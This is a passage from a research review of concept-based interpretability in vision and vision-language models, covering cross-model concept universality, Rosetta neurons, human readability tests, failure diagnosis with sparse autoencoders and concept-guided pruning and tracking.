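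Both groups measured importance for reconstruction, not for the model's output, but they did so differently. Mahner and colleagues removed a dimension and recorded how much less of the variation in the similarity table the remaining ones explained. Thasarathan and colleagues calculated a concept's *energy*, the squared length of its average contribution to the activations:

$$\text{energy}=\bigl(p\,m\,\lVert w\rVert\bigr)^2$$

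Here *p* is the share of patches on which the concept fires, *m* is its mean coefficient on those patches and *w* is its dictionary vector. (This version ignores coefficients below the firing threshold.) The number of patches on which it fires in all three models, out of *N*, is

$$c=N\,p\,\mathrm{CFP}$$

where CFP is the co-fire proportion, the share of the concept's firings that coincide in all the models. Both quantities increase with *p*, so frequent concepts will tend to look both important and universal. Three invented concepts show the effect. Each has the same strength (*m*‖*w*‖ = 10) and the same co-fire proportion of 0.3, in a collection of one million patches:

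| Share of patches on which the concept fires | Patches on which it fires in all models | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1 |

Importance and co-firing rise together, although the models agree on exactly 30% of the firings in every case. Frequency alone can also produce a correlation as large as the published one. If firing frequency, squared strength (*m*‖*w*‖)² and co-fire proportion vary independently and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the logarithms of energy and co-firing is 2/√10, or 0.63. The exact match with the published value is a coincidence, since we don't know how much the three factors actually vary.

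The higher figure of 0.89 is also problematic because it covers only concepts with more than 1,000 co-fires. This excludes any important concepts that the models rarely share, which would be the counterexamples.

Thasarathan and colleagues do not report a correlation that controls for how often concepts fire. They could compare concepts that fire equally often and check whether those with a higher co-fire proportion also contribute more strongly. Repeating the comparison with separately trained dictionaries would also avoid joint training's bias towards shared concepts.

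Frequency is less likely to distort Mahner and colleagues' result, because the squared cosine does not depend on the overall size of the weights and the shuffled baseline corrects for dimensions that are active on many images. But with only 50 dimensions per model, the analysis can include few minor concepts. If most model-specific concepts are minor, the correlation would be weaker than in a full inventory.

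The evidence does not establish that shared concepts matter more for reconstruction after accounting for frequency. Kondapaneni and colleagues found several poorly matched concepts of medium or high importance to a model's output in three of their four model pairs. Keeping only universal concepts could therefore discard some that influence the model's decisions.

### Rosetta Neurons in larger models

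The 162-model comparison did not find higher average universality in larger models. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues asked whether larger models have more Rosetta Neurons, which are individual neurons that respond alike in separately trained models.

They compared models from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families with image generators of similar size, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each pair of models processed 50,000 generated images, and only mutual nearest neighbours counted as matches. The number of matches, *R*, followed a power law in the average number of neurons, *x*:

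$$R=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

with *α* between about 0.5 and 0.7. The smallest vision models had about 40,000 neurons and the largest about 600,000, a 15-fold increase. An exponent in this range means that the number of matches grows four- to sevenfold, while their share of all neurons falls to between 26% and 44% of its starting value. Larger models have more neurons in common, but a smaller fraction of their neurons is shared.

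The trend also held for only those neurons that recurred in more than two families, and in language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Untrained networks showed no such growth, so more candidate neurons alone do not produce it. The close fit (*R*² around 0.99) is weaker evidence than it may seem, because DINOv2 comes in only four sizes and a curve can easily fit so few points.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by competition between features for neurons. Suppose a network represents more features than it has neurons, and a few features are much more useful than the rest. The most useful features can each dominate a neuron, which makes that neuron easy to match in another model. The other features share neurons in combinations that differ between models. In a larger network, more features dominate a neuron, but the number of neurons with mixed features grows faster.

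Under this account, shared neurons should become more selective with scale while the others remain mixed. The researchers observed this in vision and language models and call it the *Neuron Polarization Effect*. It fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that shared dimensions are easier to interpret, although they decomposed image similarities rather than matching neurons.

Larger models may share just as large a fraction of their concepts as smaller ones, even though a smaller share of their neurons match. Neurons can go unmatched because two models mix the same features differently, as Longon and colleagues showed, or use different numbers of neurons for one concept. Matching dictionary concepts instead of neurons across the same range of sizes would separate these effects from a real decline in sharing.

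### How well people understand six transformers

Shared concepts are easier to interpret on average, but this does not show which models have the concepts that are easiest to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared two ViTs trained on class labels with four *foundation models*, which learn from broad data and serve as a basis for many tasks. The four were DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. All six models were Base size except the smaller supervised model, ViT-S.

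Colin and colleagues showed that earlier human tests can give misleading rankings. In those tests, participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, participants should have been right half the time. Instead, they were right in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, presumably by ruling out what the unit did not represent. The ResNet had scored higher than the ViT in the original test (83% compared with 80%), but the ViT exceeded its baseline by more.

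For the new test, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final activations and chose the three concepts that contributed most to classifying each of 559 images. Participants saw nine top images for a concept, along with heatmaps and a synthesized picture. Some then clicked where they expected the concept to appear in a new image, and others described the concept in a sentence. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

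*Localizability* is the score for the clicks, where chance is 50. *Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the concept's top images according to CLIP, where chance is 0.19. *Agreement* measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept are. The table gives each model's scores. Its third column gives the localizability scores for the same clicks when the heatmaps are computed with a different method.

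| Model | Localizability | Localizability, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

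Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement, but participants were most confident in their descriptions of its concepts. People can therefore think they understand a concept when they do not, which is another reason to test names on new images.

The result for ViT-B holds with both heatmap methods, but the comparison with ViT-S is less stable. ViT-S was less than one point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 with the original heatmaps and about three points behind them with the other heatmaps. The gap between foundation and supervised models therefore depends largely on one supervised network. ImageNet also supplied the images for training the autoencoders and selecting the concepts, which may favour models trained to sort images into labelled classes over models that learned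 from broader collections.

Unstable autoencoders are a less likely explanation. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model and repeated the analysis with only the concepts that reappeared. Localizability changed by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead. Despite its low scores, DINOv2 had the largest share of reappearing concepts (84%), so stable concepts are not necessarily readable.

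#### What goes with readability?

The researchers found no significant correlation between readability and performance at classifying images, segmenting scenes or grouping parts of an object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlations with classification and segmentation ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, so the data are also compatible with a substantial trade-off.

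Readability correlated with *locality*, which measures how concentrated a concept's heatmaps are. The correlations were 0.91 for localizability and 0.99 for plausibility. A concept confined to a dog's ear is easier for people to point at than one spread over half the scene. Models whose similarities matched human judgments about broad categories also had more readable concepts, with correlations of about 0.85 on THINGS, but on another dataset of such judgments the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with humans about finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, had no clear relationship with readability.

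The correlation with locality is the more promising one, because it appears in all three measures and has a plausible mechanism. But it comes from only six models, and the analysis tested nine properties against three measures, so it could be due to chance. DINOv3 is consistent with the correlation, since its training explicitly encourages local features and it was easier to localize than DINOv2, but the two models also differ in other ways. Training otherwise identical models with and without the part of the objective that encourages local features would test the explanation.

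Mahner and colleagues' results also point to broad categories, because universal dimensions correspond to kinds of object and predict human similarity judgments. The least readable foundation models might therefore share the fewest concepts with other models, but nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would be to measure how often the concepts in Colin and colleagues' study recur in the other five models.

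### The Platonic hypothesis and its Aristotelian critique

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as models grow, their representations become more alike despite differences in architecture, objective and data, even between models of images and models of text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. On this view, photographs and sentences are different traces of the same world, so models that learn either well enough should arrive at similar representations.

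In a 2026 critique, Gröger and colleagues found that agreement between models about near neighbours survives correction for chance, while most of the growth in global similarity does not. They therefore take an "Aristotelian" view, in which models agree on relations between individual things. For example, two models can both place a spaniel next to other spaniels, even if one places dogs closer to horses and the other places them closer to sofas.

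The 162-model study found common dimensions for broad concepts such as animals and food, which is compatible with both the Platonic and Aristotelian views. Its similarity tables give most weight to nearby images, so dimensions that group animals can emerge from many overlapping neighbourhoods even if models differ in how they relate animals to furniture. Repeating the analysis with a larger *σ*, which gives distant images more weight, would show whether the same dimensions remain universal.

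Concept-level evidence on scale gives the Platonic hypothesis limited support. The number of Rosetta Neurons increases with model size, but their share of all neurons falls. Average universality does not rise with model size or accuracy. That result is not decisive, because Mahner and colleagues compared every model with all the others, including small and weak ones. Large models could become more like each other without becoming more like a small depth estimator. A fairer test would compute universality separately among the most capable models and among the least capable.

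Some indirect evidence supports the claim about images and text. A language model's representations of object names tend to predict the most universal visual dimensions best, so part of what vision models share also appears in language. This overlap falls short of a common representation, since Lee and colleagues found that the same kind of object had clearly different directions for images and captions, even in models trained to match the two.

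Concepts add little to existing scores for ranking whole models, because average universality and CKA put the 162 models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.89). But a moderate CKA score could mean that two models match loosely on every concept, or that they match closely on some and not at all on others. Mahner and colleagues found both highly universal and highly specific dimensions in most models, which favours the second explanation. The specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the universal ones, so a theory of convergence has to account for both.

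## Using concepts to explain and predict model failures

A list of shared and model-specific concepts does not by itself explain why a model makes mistakes. That takes a diagnosis, which connects a particular concept to particular errors. A complete diagnosis has four steps:

1. Find a concept that is stronger or weaker in images the model gets wrong than in similar images it gets right.
2. Change the concept inside the model and check that the output changes as predicted, and by more than it does after an equally large change to a random concept.
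3. Use the concept to predict which new images the model will get wrong.
4. Repair the model, then check on new images that these errors have become rarer and others have not become more common.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs of mugs. A "hand" concept is active in 60 of the mislabelled photographs and in 90 of the other 900. The error rate is 40% (60 of 150) when the concept is active and about 5% (40 of 850) when it is not. The concept may not cause the errors, because hands also hide the mugs' handles, which could cause them instead. If removing the concept corrects 45 of the 60 errors and removing a random concept corrects only five, the classifier's use of the concept is a likely cause. On new photographs, the error rate should again be near 40% when the concept is active, and ideally the concept should predict errors better than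 the classifier's confidence does. One possible repair is to add training photographs of mugs in people's hands.

Most published work covers only part of the task of explaining and predicting model failures with concepts. RSVC's replacement test shows that a concept affects the output but does not connect it to errors. RDX linked its maple concepts to differences in the number of correctly labelled images, but these differences were only two to four images per grid.

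### Querying several models with the same words

Anyone who suspects a concept such as "hand" first has to measure it in the model. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed how to do this with words instead of example images. CLIP has a text encoder whose output is directly comparable to its image activations, but most vision models have none. The researchers therefore ran ImageNet's training images through both CLIP and another model, and fitted a linear map from the other model's activations to CLIP's:

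$$\min_{M,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert M f(x_i)+b-g(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's activation for image *x*, *g*(*x*) is CLIP's, and *M* and *b* are the map's parameters. To query a concept, researchers encode phrases such as "a photo of red food" with CLIP's text encoder, average the results and compute the cosine similarity with the mapped activation. Each model needs only one map. Researchers can then query the model with any number of words and use the same words to query every other mapped model.

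The map preserved a surprising amount of information. Self-supervised ViTs, which are trained without labels, sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most of the mapped models recognized colours better than CLIP. For a ResNet-50, tested on 28 attributes of animals and vehicles, an image with an attribute scored higher for that attribute than an image without it about 80% of the time.

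As a diagnostic test, Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes, which ImageNet models often misclassify. The ResNet-50's activations were clearly more similar to "indoors" on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The researchers suggest monitoring many such concepts in a deployed model and flagging any that shift.

This test found a difference between two collections but did not show that the difference causes errors. ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which could cause errors too, and the researchers did not check whether the ResNet-50 fails more often on the photographs that score highest for "indoors". They also knew in advance which difference the test should find. High scores can be misleading, because a model that represents sofas and lamps but not "indoors" could still score high if the map uses sofas and lamps to predict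 CLIP's activation. Low scores are also ambiguous. Most models recognized digits only slightly better than chance, and CLIP did far better but still struggled, so part of the difficulty may lie in how CLIP represents digits.

Later studies have reused the map. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to describe the features behind a classifier's decision in words, choosing from descriptions that other AI models propose. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) added an intervention in which they map an activation into CLIP's space, erase one or more named concepts, map the result back and check whether the label changes. The search returns minimal sets of concepts, from which none can be left out. Erasing some of these sets changes the label, while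 others preserve it when everything else is erased.

The researchers tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs and satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. In one error they studied, a VGG19 model labelled lakes as pasture. For these images, one version of the search found an average of 665 minimal sets of concepts per image that changed the label when erased. When so many different erasures change the label, any one of them is weak evidence about what caused the error.

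Canizales and colleagues therefore looked for explanations that recur. They randomly split the images with a given error into two halves and compared the most frequent explanations in each. They report that explanations carry over to unseen images. But both halves contain only misclassified images, so an explanation could be frequent in both even if it were just as common among images of lakes that the model labels correctly. Predicting errors would require testing explanations on both correctly and incorrectly classified images.

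### Changing discovered concepts

A text query can find only what the user thinks to ask about. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a 24,576-concept SAE on each of CLIP and DINOv2 and looked through the results.

CLIP had a concept that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest concept in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP concept responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, while DINOv2 had separate concepts for details such as crumpled metal. Stevens and colleagues attribute these differences to CLIP's training with text, but the training images or how the concepts were extracted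 could also be responsible, as with the USAE's model-specific concepts.

They then tested concepts by changing them. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so the procedure records the missing part, changes a coefficient, reconstructs the activation and adds the missing part back. This is equivalent to moving the original activation along the concept's vector *w*:

$$x' = x+(u'-u)\,w$$

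where *u* is the old coefficient and *u*′ the new one. In the invented zebra example, "stripes" was (2, 0, 1). If the real activation for the zebra's legs were (2.1, 2, 3.2) and the stripes coefficient 1, removing stripes would give (0.1, 2, 2.2). The small deviations from the dictionary's reconstruction remain, so they cannot cause a change in the output.

In a photograph of a blue jay, reducing CLIP's "blue feathers" concept changed the label to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a beach scene, removing DINOv2's "sand" concept everywhere changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene almost unaffected. Both changes fit the concepts' names well, but these are selected examples and don't measure how often such edits work. The original labels were also correct, so the experiments show how to test a suspected cause of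 a failure but don't diagnose one.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, measured the effect of such removals over many images. They trained a sparse network to imitate the small networks inside a ViT's layers, using concepts from the current layer and all earlier ones. The strength of a link between two concepts is the product of two factors: how strongly the first feeds into the second through the learned weights, and how often both are active together. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten concepts with the strongest links to the class by their average values:

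| Model | Original accuracy | Ten random concepts replaced | Ten most strongly linked concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Random replacements changed accuracy by up to six percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the drops in the last column are much larger. Choosing concepts by only one of the two factors lowered accuracy less, to 0.48 or 0.50 for CLIP.

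Chen and colleagues also identified the concepts behind individual predictions and intervened on those that carried misleading cues. This outperformed existing methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. This is good evidence that changing concepts can correct errors. However, the bias in Waterbirds is deliberate and well known, so the result does not show that the method would find an unknown bias.

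### A cat, a collie and a cup

Other studies start from a single error and trace it backwards. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, did this for a ResNet50 with an *interlayer concept graph*, whose arrows show which concepts in one layer contribute to which concepts in a later one. They build it as follows:

1. Cluster the activations of each layer and treat the cluster centres as concepts.
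2. Rebuild an image's activations in an earlier layer from that layer's concepts.
3. Run the layers in between and measure how closely the result points in the direction of a later concept.
4. Estimate each earlier concept's effect on this measure by averaging slopes, as RSVC does for importance. This gives the strength of each arrow.

To choose the method for the last step, the researchers removed earlier concepts in order of estimated importance on 100 ImageNet images. The later concepts weakened fastest when the order came from the averaged slopes.

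In their first case, the network labels a tiger cat, a type of striped cat, as a boxer dog. The graph has two main routes, one from the lower half of the photograph through striped legs and a striped face to "tiger cat", and the other from the upper half to "boxer". Kim, Han and Kwak conclude that the network failed to resolve the conflict between the two labels. But a picture with evidence for both animals is ambiguous, so it is not clear that the network has a fault to repair.

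The second case is an attack in which a calculated change to the pixels makes the network label a border collie as a sea slug. In the graph, a strong concept for black and white stripes, normally associated with the dog's coat, combines with a weak concept for sea-slug wrinkles. These produce, in a higher layer, a "sea slug" concept that outweighs the collie concept.

The researchers describe both cases as qualitative. The removal test supports the arrows in general, but it does not show that these particular routes caused these two errors, so the graph's detailed explanations of the two images are still hypotheses. Deleting the boxer route and checking whether "tiger cat" returns would test the first explanation. Attacking many collie images and checking how often the same stripe and wrinkle concepts are involved would test the second.

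In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine models that give text answers to questions about images. Their vision encoder converts the image into activations, which a language model uses to write the answer. The researchers trained an SAE with 32,768 concepts on a CLIP encoder and analysed LLaVA-Next-8B. To find the concepts relevant to a word in the answer, they average the coefficients over all patches, giving more weight to patches with high attention for that word. Users can then remove groups of related concepts. Removing just one often isn't enough, because a closely related concept can take its place.

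Lim and colleagues present three cases:

- Asked whether a cup is on a surface or a hand, the model answered "surface", although concepts for knitted gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten".
- Asked whether an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting or standing, it answered "sitting". Concepts for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".
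- Shown a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, it described a duck. Weakening the duck concepts and strengthening the rabbit concepts made it describe a rabbit.

The walking-frame case is the most convincing diagnosis because the intervention corrected an actual error, but the question had only two possible answers, so almost any disruption might have changed the answer. The mitten case is weaker because the new wording gives a hint about the answer. A good control would be a picture of a cup on a table beside a mitten. The duck case shows that the encoder can represent more than the answer includes, but it does not involve an error.

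Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the tool suits interactive use, not large automated experiments, and that it does not trace the visual concepts inside the language model. A next step would be to test whether active wheelchair concepts predict wrong answers across many questions about posture.

### Removing concepts from three vision-language models

In August 2026, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, looked for concepts inside the language model instead of the vision encoder. They compared each language model before and after it learned to use images. Their method, MMDiff, starts with an SAE for the original language model and continues training it on the activations of the image-using version. It then keeps only concepts that meet all of the following conditions:

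- The concept's vector is among the 25% that rotated most during the additional training.
- The concept is active when the model processes images.
- It is active much more often on the target type of question, such as questions about position, than on general ones.
- It stays active when a neutral request replaces the original question, so it does not merely respond to words like "left".

To remove a concept with vector *v* of length 1, the researchers subtract its contribution from every activation *y* at the text positions in all layers:

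$$y \leftarrow y-(y^{\top}v)\,v$$

They tested one concept at a time. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| Concepts removed | Model | Number of concepts | Measure | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | LLaVA-MORE | 10 | Accuracy on spatial questions | −10.1 |
| Spatial relations | PaliGemma 2 | 10 | Accuracy on spatial questions | −12.3 |
| Spatial relations | InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | Accuracy on spatial questions | −14.6 |
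| Reading text | PaliGemma 2 | 5 | Accuracy on text in images | −16.9 |
| Unsafe content | PaliGemma 2 | 1,061 | Success rate of harmful requests | −9.7 |

Accuracy on general questions hardly changed, and removing random concepts lowered PaliGemma 2's spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points. The comparison with the original language model was also necessary. When Batra and colleagues selected concepts only by how often they were active on spatial questions, removing them lowered accuracy on general questions by 26 points. For LLaVA-MORE, removing the spatial concepts found by an SAE trained from scratch had no effect.

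The spatial averages probably overstate the effect of a typical concept, because they cover the concepts with the largest drops and the researchers tested each concept on questions similar to those that activate it most. The figure for unsafe content is more representative because it covers all the candidate concepts. But removing some of these concepts makes the model produce nonsense instead of a refusal, and nonsense also counts as a failed attack unless researchers filter it out.

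MMDiff therefore provides much better evidence of causal effects than the single cases, but mostly for abilities, not errors. Removing a "left of" concept shows that the model needs it to answer correctly, but doesn't explain why the model gets other questions about left and right wrong. The safety experiment comes closer to repairing a failure, since complying with a harmful request is a failure and removing the concepts made compliance rarer.

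### Failures that several models share

Users may be able to avoid one model's failure by switching to another model or combining several, but this does not work when all the available models share the failure. Diagnosing a shared failure also requires more evidence, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. One may lack the relevant concept, while the other represents it but does not use it.

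Most of the studies above diagnose models one at a time. Batra and colleagues tested three model families and Canizales and colleagues tested five trained classifiers, but both groups searched for concepts in each model separately and did not ask whether shared errors had a common cause. Two other studies come closer by examining failures that several models share. *From What to How* (2025) found that the same problems with matching text to visual concepts persist across several versions of CLIP. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) diagnosed a failure common to ten image-text models.

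In a search for "a dog to the left of a sofa", models that match images with text return images with the dog on either side of the sofa. The models compute an activation for each image patch, then *pool* these into one vector for the whole image and compare it with the vector for the text. Information about left and right could therefore be missing from the patch activations, be lost in pooling, or remain in the pooled vector without affecting the comparison.

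To separate these explanations, the researchers used mirror images. If *z*(*I*) is the pooled vector of an image and *z*(*FI*) that of its mirror image, everything that distinguishes the two lies in

$$z^-(I)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(I)-z(FI)\bigr)$$

On clean photographs of two objects, a linear classifier trained on this component identified left and right with 77% to 99% accuracy. The models' own comparison of images with captions stayed at chance, about 50%. A search through a million captions found one that worked for only one of the ten models, with a median accuracy of 68%. Pooling therefore preserves the left-right information in these photographs, but comparing them with captions does not reliably recover it.

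The result was different for synthetic images of two objects on a plain background. The pooled vector still showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but in nine of the ten models it no longer showed which object was where, although the patches did. The same failure therefore has two causes, depending on the images.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also predicted each model's accuracy from the geometry of its vectors:

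$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{m}{2s}\right)$$

*m* is the gap between the average image vectors for "left" and "right", and *s* is the standard deviation of the image vectors around those averages. Both are measured along the direction in which the vectors of the two captions differ. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the caption difference is at right angles to the image difference, *m* is 0 and the predicted accuracy is Φ(0) = 0.5, which is chance. The predictions for left and right were off by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, but always predicting 50% would probably have done about as well. The predictions for vertical relations are more informative, because accuracy ranged from 51% to 73% across the models and the predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points. The formula explains differences between models, but it does not predict which individual images will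 cause errors.

The repair stores an extra vector for each image that summarizes the patch activations together with their positions. In a search over 118,287 images, this raised the accuracy of choosing the correct arrangement over its reverse from 51–53% to 81–96%. It did not change the ranking for searches that named no spatial relation. By contrast, training on more captions with spatial relations did not fix the models' own comparison of images with text at the scales tested.

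This is the most complete diagnosis among the studies here because the researchers located the fault, made a prediction and successfully repaired the model. But all ten models learned from image-text pairs, so the failure may be specific to that type of model. The researchers also chose the concept in advance and did not need a dictionary of concepts to study it.

Shared dictionaries could help researchers find unsuspected causes of failure that several models have in common. For example, researchers could train a USAE on three classifiers and look for concepts that are unusually strong in images all three misclassify. If removing the same concept from each classifier corrected the errors, that would be good evidence of a common cause.

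### Would simpler tools do as well?

The left-right diagnosis relied on linear classifiers and mirror images, which raises the question of whether SAEs and similar methods are worth the effort. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compared an SAE-based method with a simpler one. Both methods look for differences between two language models by comparing their answers to the same 1,000 prompts. The simpler method has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarizes each group. The SAE-based method feeds the answers to a separate language model with an SAE and selects the concepts whose frequency differs most between the two sets.

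The researchers tested the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts for each of three pairs of models. The two methods were about equally accurate, and their findings applied about equally often, but the simpler method usually described differences at a more useful level. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it identified more tables in one model's answers, while the SAE-based method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. In another pair, only the simpler method detected that one model's answers were much shorter, at 68 tokens compared with 496.

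This result is indirect evidence about vision because the study covers only language models and applies its SAE to their answers, not their internal activations. A written answer also gives a language model far more to describe than an image classifier's output, which may be a single label. The visual equivalent would be to show an AI model the images that two classifiers label differently and ask what those images have in common.

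Defenders of SAEs often say they are useful for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Batra and colleagues' steering experiment is consistent with the claim about known concepts. To improve PaliGemma 2's spatial answers, they first steered the model with the average difference between its activations for contrasting captions, which requires no SAE. This raised accuracy by 9.0 percentage points. Applying the method at several layers increased the gain to 10.8 points, and adding the vectors of SAE concepts increased it to 12.6, so the initial method accounted for about 70% of the total gain.

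SAEs have a clearer advantage over queries in words for discovery. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that users of their map still have to guess which concepts might matter. SAEs don't require these guesses, and *ConceptScope* (2025) uses one to look for biases in image collections without human labels. *BlueGlass* (2025) reports an unexpected finding in Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects named in text. One SAE concept responded to hands, and the model tended to report knives or phones near hands even when those objects were absent or unclear. Intervening on this concept and testing new images could show whether it contributes to these detections.

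But the defence does not fully answer Kempf and colleagues, who tested discovery and found that the simpler method did just as well. The defence is stronger for properties that a model's outputs do not reveal. One of their language models had learned to assume that its user was female, and neither method detected this from its answers, though analysing its activations might have.

The claim about discovery needs to be tested on vision models with planted failures. Researchers could train classifiers with several hidden faults, such as mistaking any object near a hand for a phone, and give separate teams the same amount of time to find them. One team would use SAE concepts, another RDX, and a third an AI model that describes the misclassified images. Each team would then predict errors on new photographs, which would help distinguish correct explanations from merely plausible ones.

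## Using concepts to choose training, pruning and architecture

Engineers can also use a concept analysis to decide how to change a model. They could remove parts that contribute little, change the training objective to strengthen or weaken a concept, transfer a concept from another model, or alter the architecture. Each change needs its own control experiment.

| Design choice | Example | Control |
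|---|---|---|
| Removing parts | Deleting the parts least important for a task | Deleting equally many parts at random, and testing other tasks too |
| Changing the training objective | Penalizing reliance on colour | Training equally long without the penalty, and with a penalty on a random direction |
| Transferring concepts | Training a small model to represent a larger model's concepts | Training it to match only the larger model's outputs |
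| Altering the architecture | Adding a component that several models seem to lack | Training the same model with and without the component |

Showing that *shared* concepts help also requires comparing concepts that several models share with equally important ones that only one model has. None of the experiments in this section makes that comparison.

### Pruning a video transformer

Each layer of a transformer runs several self-attention units, called *heads*, in parallel. Kowal and colleagues searched four video transformers for shared concepts. They also used importance scores to decide which heads they could remove from one of these models.

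The scores come from masking large random sets of concepts, since other heads often make up for the loss of a single one. The importance of concept *i* is

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p-p_k)\,m_{ik}$$

where *K* is the number of random sets, *p* the original performance and *p*ₖ the performance with set *k* masked. The value of *m*ᵢₖ is 1 if set *k* contains concept *i* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose concepts A and B carry the same information and C is useless. Accuracy is 80% as long as A or B remains, and 20% when both are masked. Masking any single concept changes nothing, so all three look unimportant. Masking A and B together lowers accuracy by 60 points, while masking either of the other two pairs has no effect. Averaged over the three pairs, A and B each score 20 and C scores 0.

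Kowal and colleagues checked the ranking of concepts by removing them from least to most important and measuring how well performance held up. For VideoMAE, which classifies actions, the score was 0.300 when the ranking came from removing single concepts and 0.607 when it came from random masking. For the model that tracks hidden objects, the two scores were nearly the same (0.274 and 0.284).

The researchers then applied random masking to VideoMAE's heads, using six classes that involve spills from a collection of short videos of people handling objects. Examples include pouring something until it overflows and trying to pour but missing. They ranked the heads by importance on training videos, removed the lowest-ranked ones and measured accuracy on validation videos.

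| Heads removed | Accuracy on the six classes | Computation (billions of operations, GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Using separate videos for ranking and testing makes this result more credible, but the published comparison does not include a model with randomly chosen heads removed or results for the other action classes. Pruning may have made the model predict spills more often, whether or not they occur, which would raise its accuracy on these six classes and lower it on videos of successful pouring.

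The reported saving in computation may be too large. All three figures are consistent with assuming that each layer's computation shrinks in proportion to its number of heads. But each layer also contains a small network that processes every vector separately, and in a transformer of this size these networks account for about half of the computation. Unless the researchers shrank these networks too, removing a third of the heads would save about 17%, not 33%.

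The test also does not show that sharing concepts across models helps, because the researchers chose heads only by their importance within VideoMAE, without using the other three models. They could test this by pruning equal numbers of heads in three ways: by importance, by whether other models have the same concepts, and at random. The first two methods could select quite different heads, since Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between universality and importance for reconstruction.

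### Tracking objects with existing concepts

Kowal and colleagues also used concepts to follow objects through videos, a task that the models had not learned. The DAVIS'16 benchmark provides videos in which people have outlined the main object. On the training videos, they identified the heads whose concepts best covered this object. In each new video, they picked the concept from these heads that best matched the outline in the first frame and used it to locate the object in the remaining frames.

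| Model | Overlap with the true outline | Overlap after refinement with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, self-supervised | 45.0% | 68.1% |
| VideoMAE, supervised | 43.1% | 66.6% |
| InternVideo | 45.8% | 68.0% |

The concepts follow objects reasonably well but outline them coarsely. SAM, a separate segmentation model, turned a box and two points from each coarse mask into a sharper outline, which raised scores by more than 20 percentage points. Researchers could measure how much the concepts contribute to the refined scores by giving SAM boxes from a simple tracking program instead.

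In the model that tracks hidden objects, concepts outlined some targets almost as accurately as the model's own output did. The best concept for containers overlapped with the true outline by 73.8%, compared with 78.2% for the output. For the tracked object itself, the best concept overlapped by only 19.2%, compared with 36.8% for the output.

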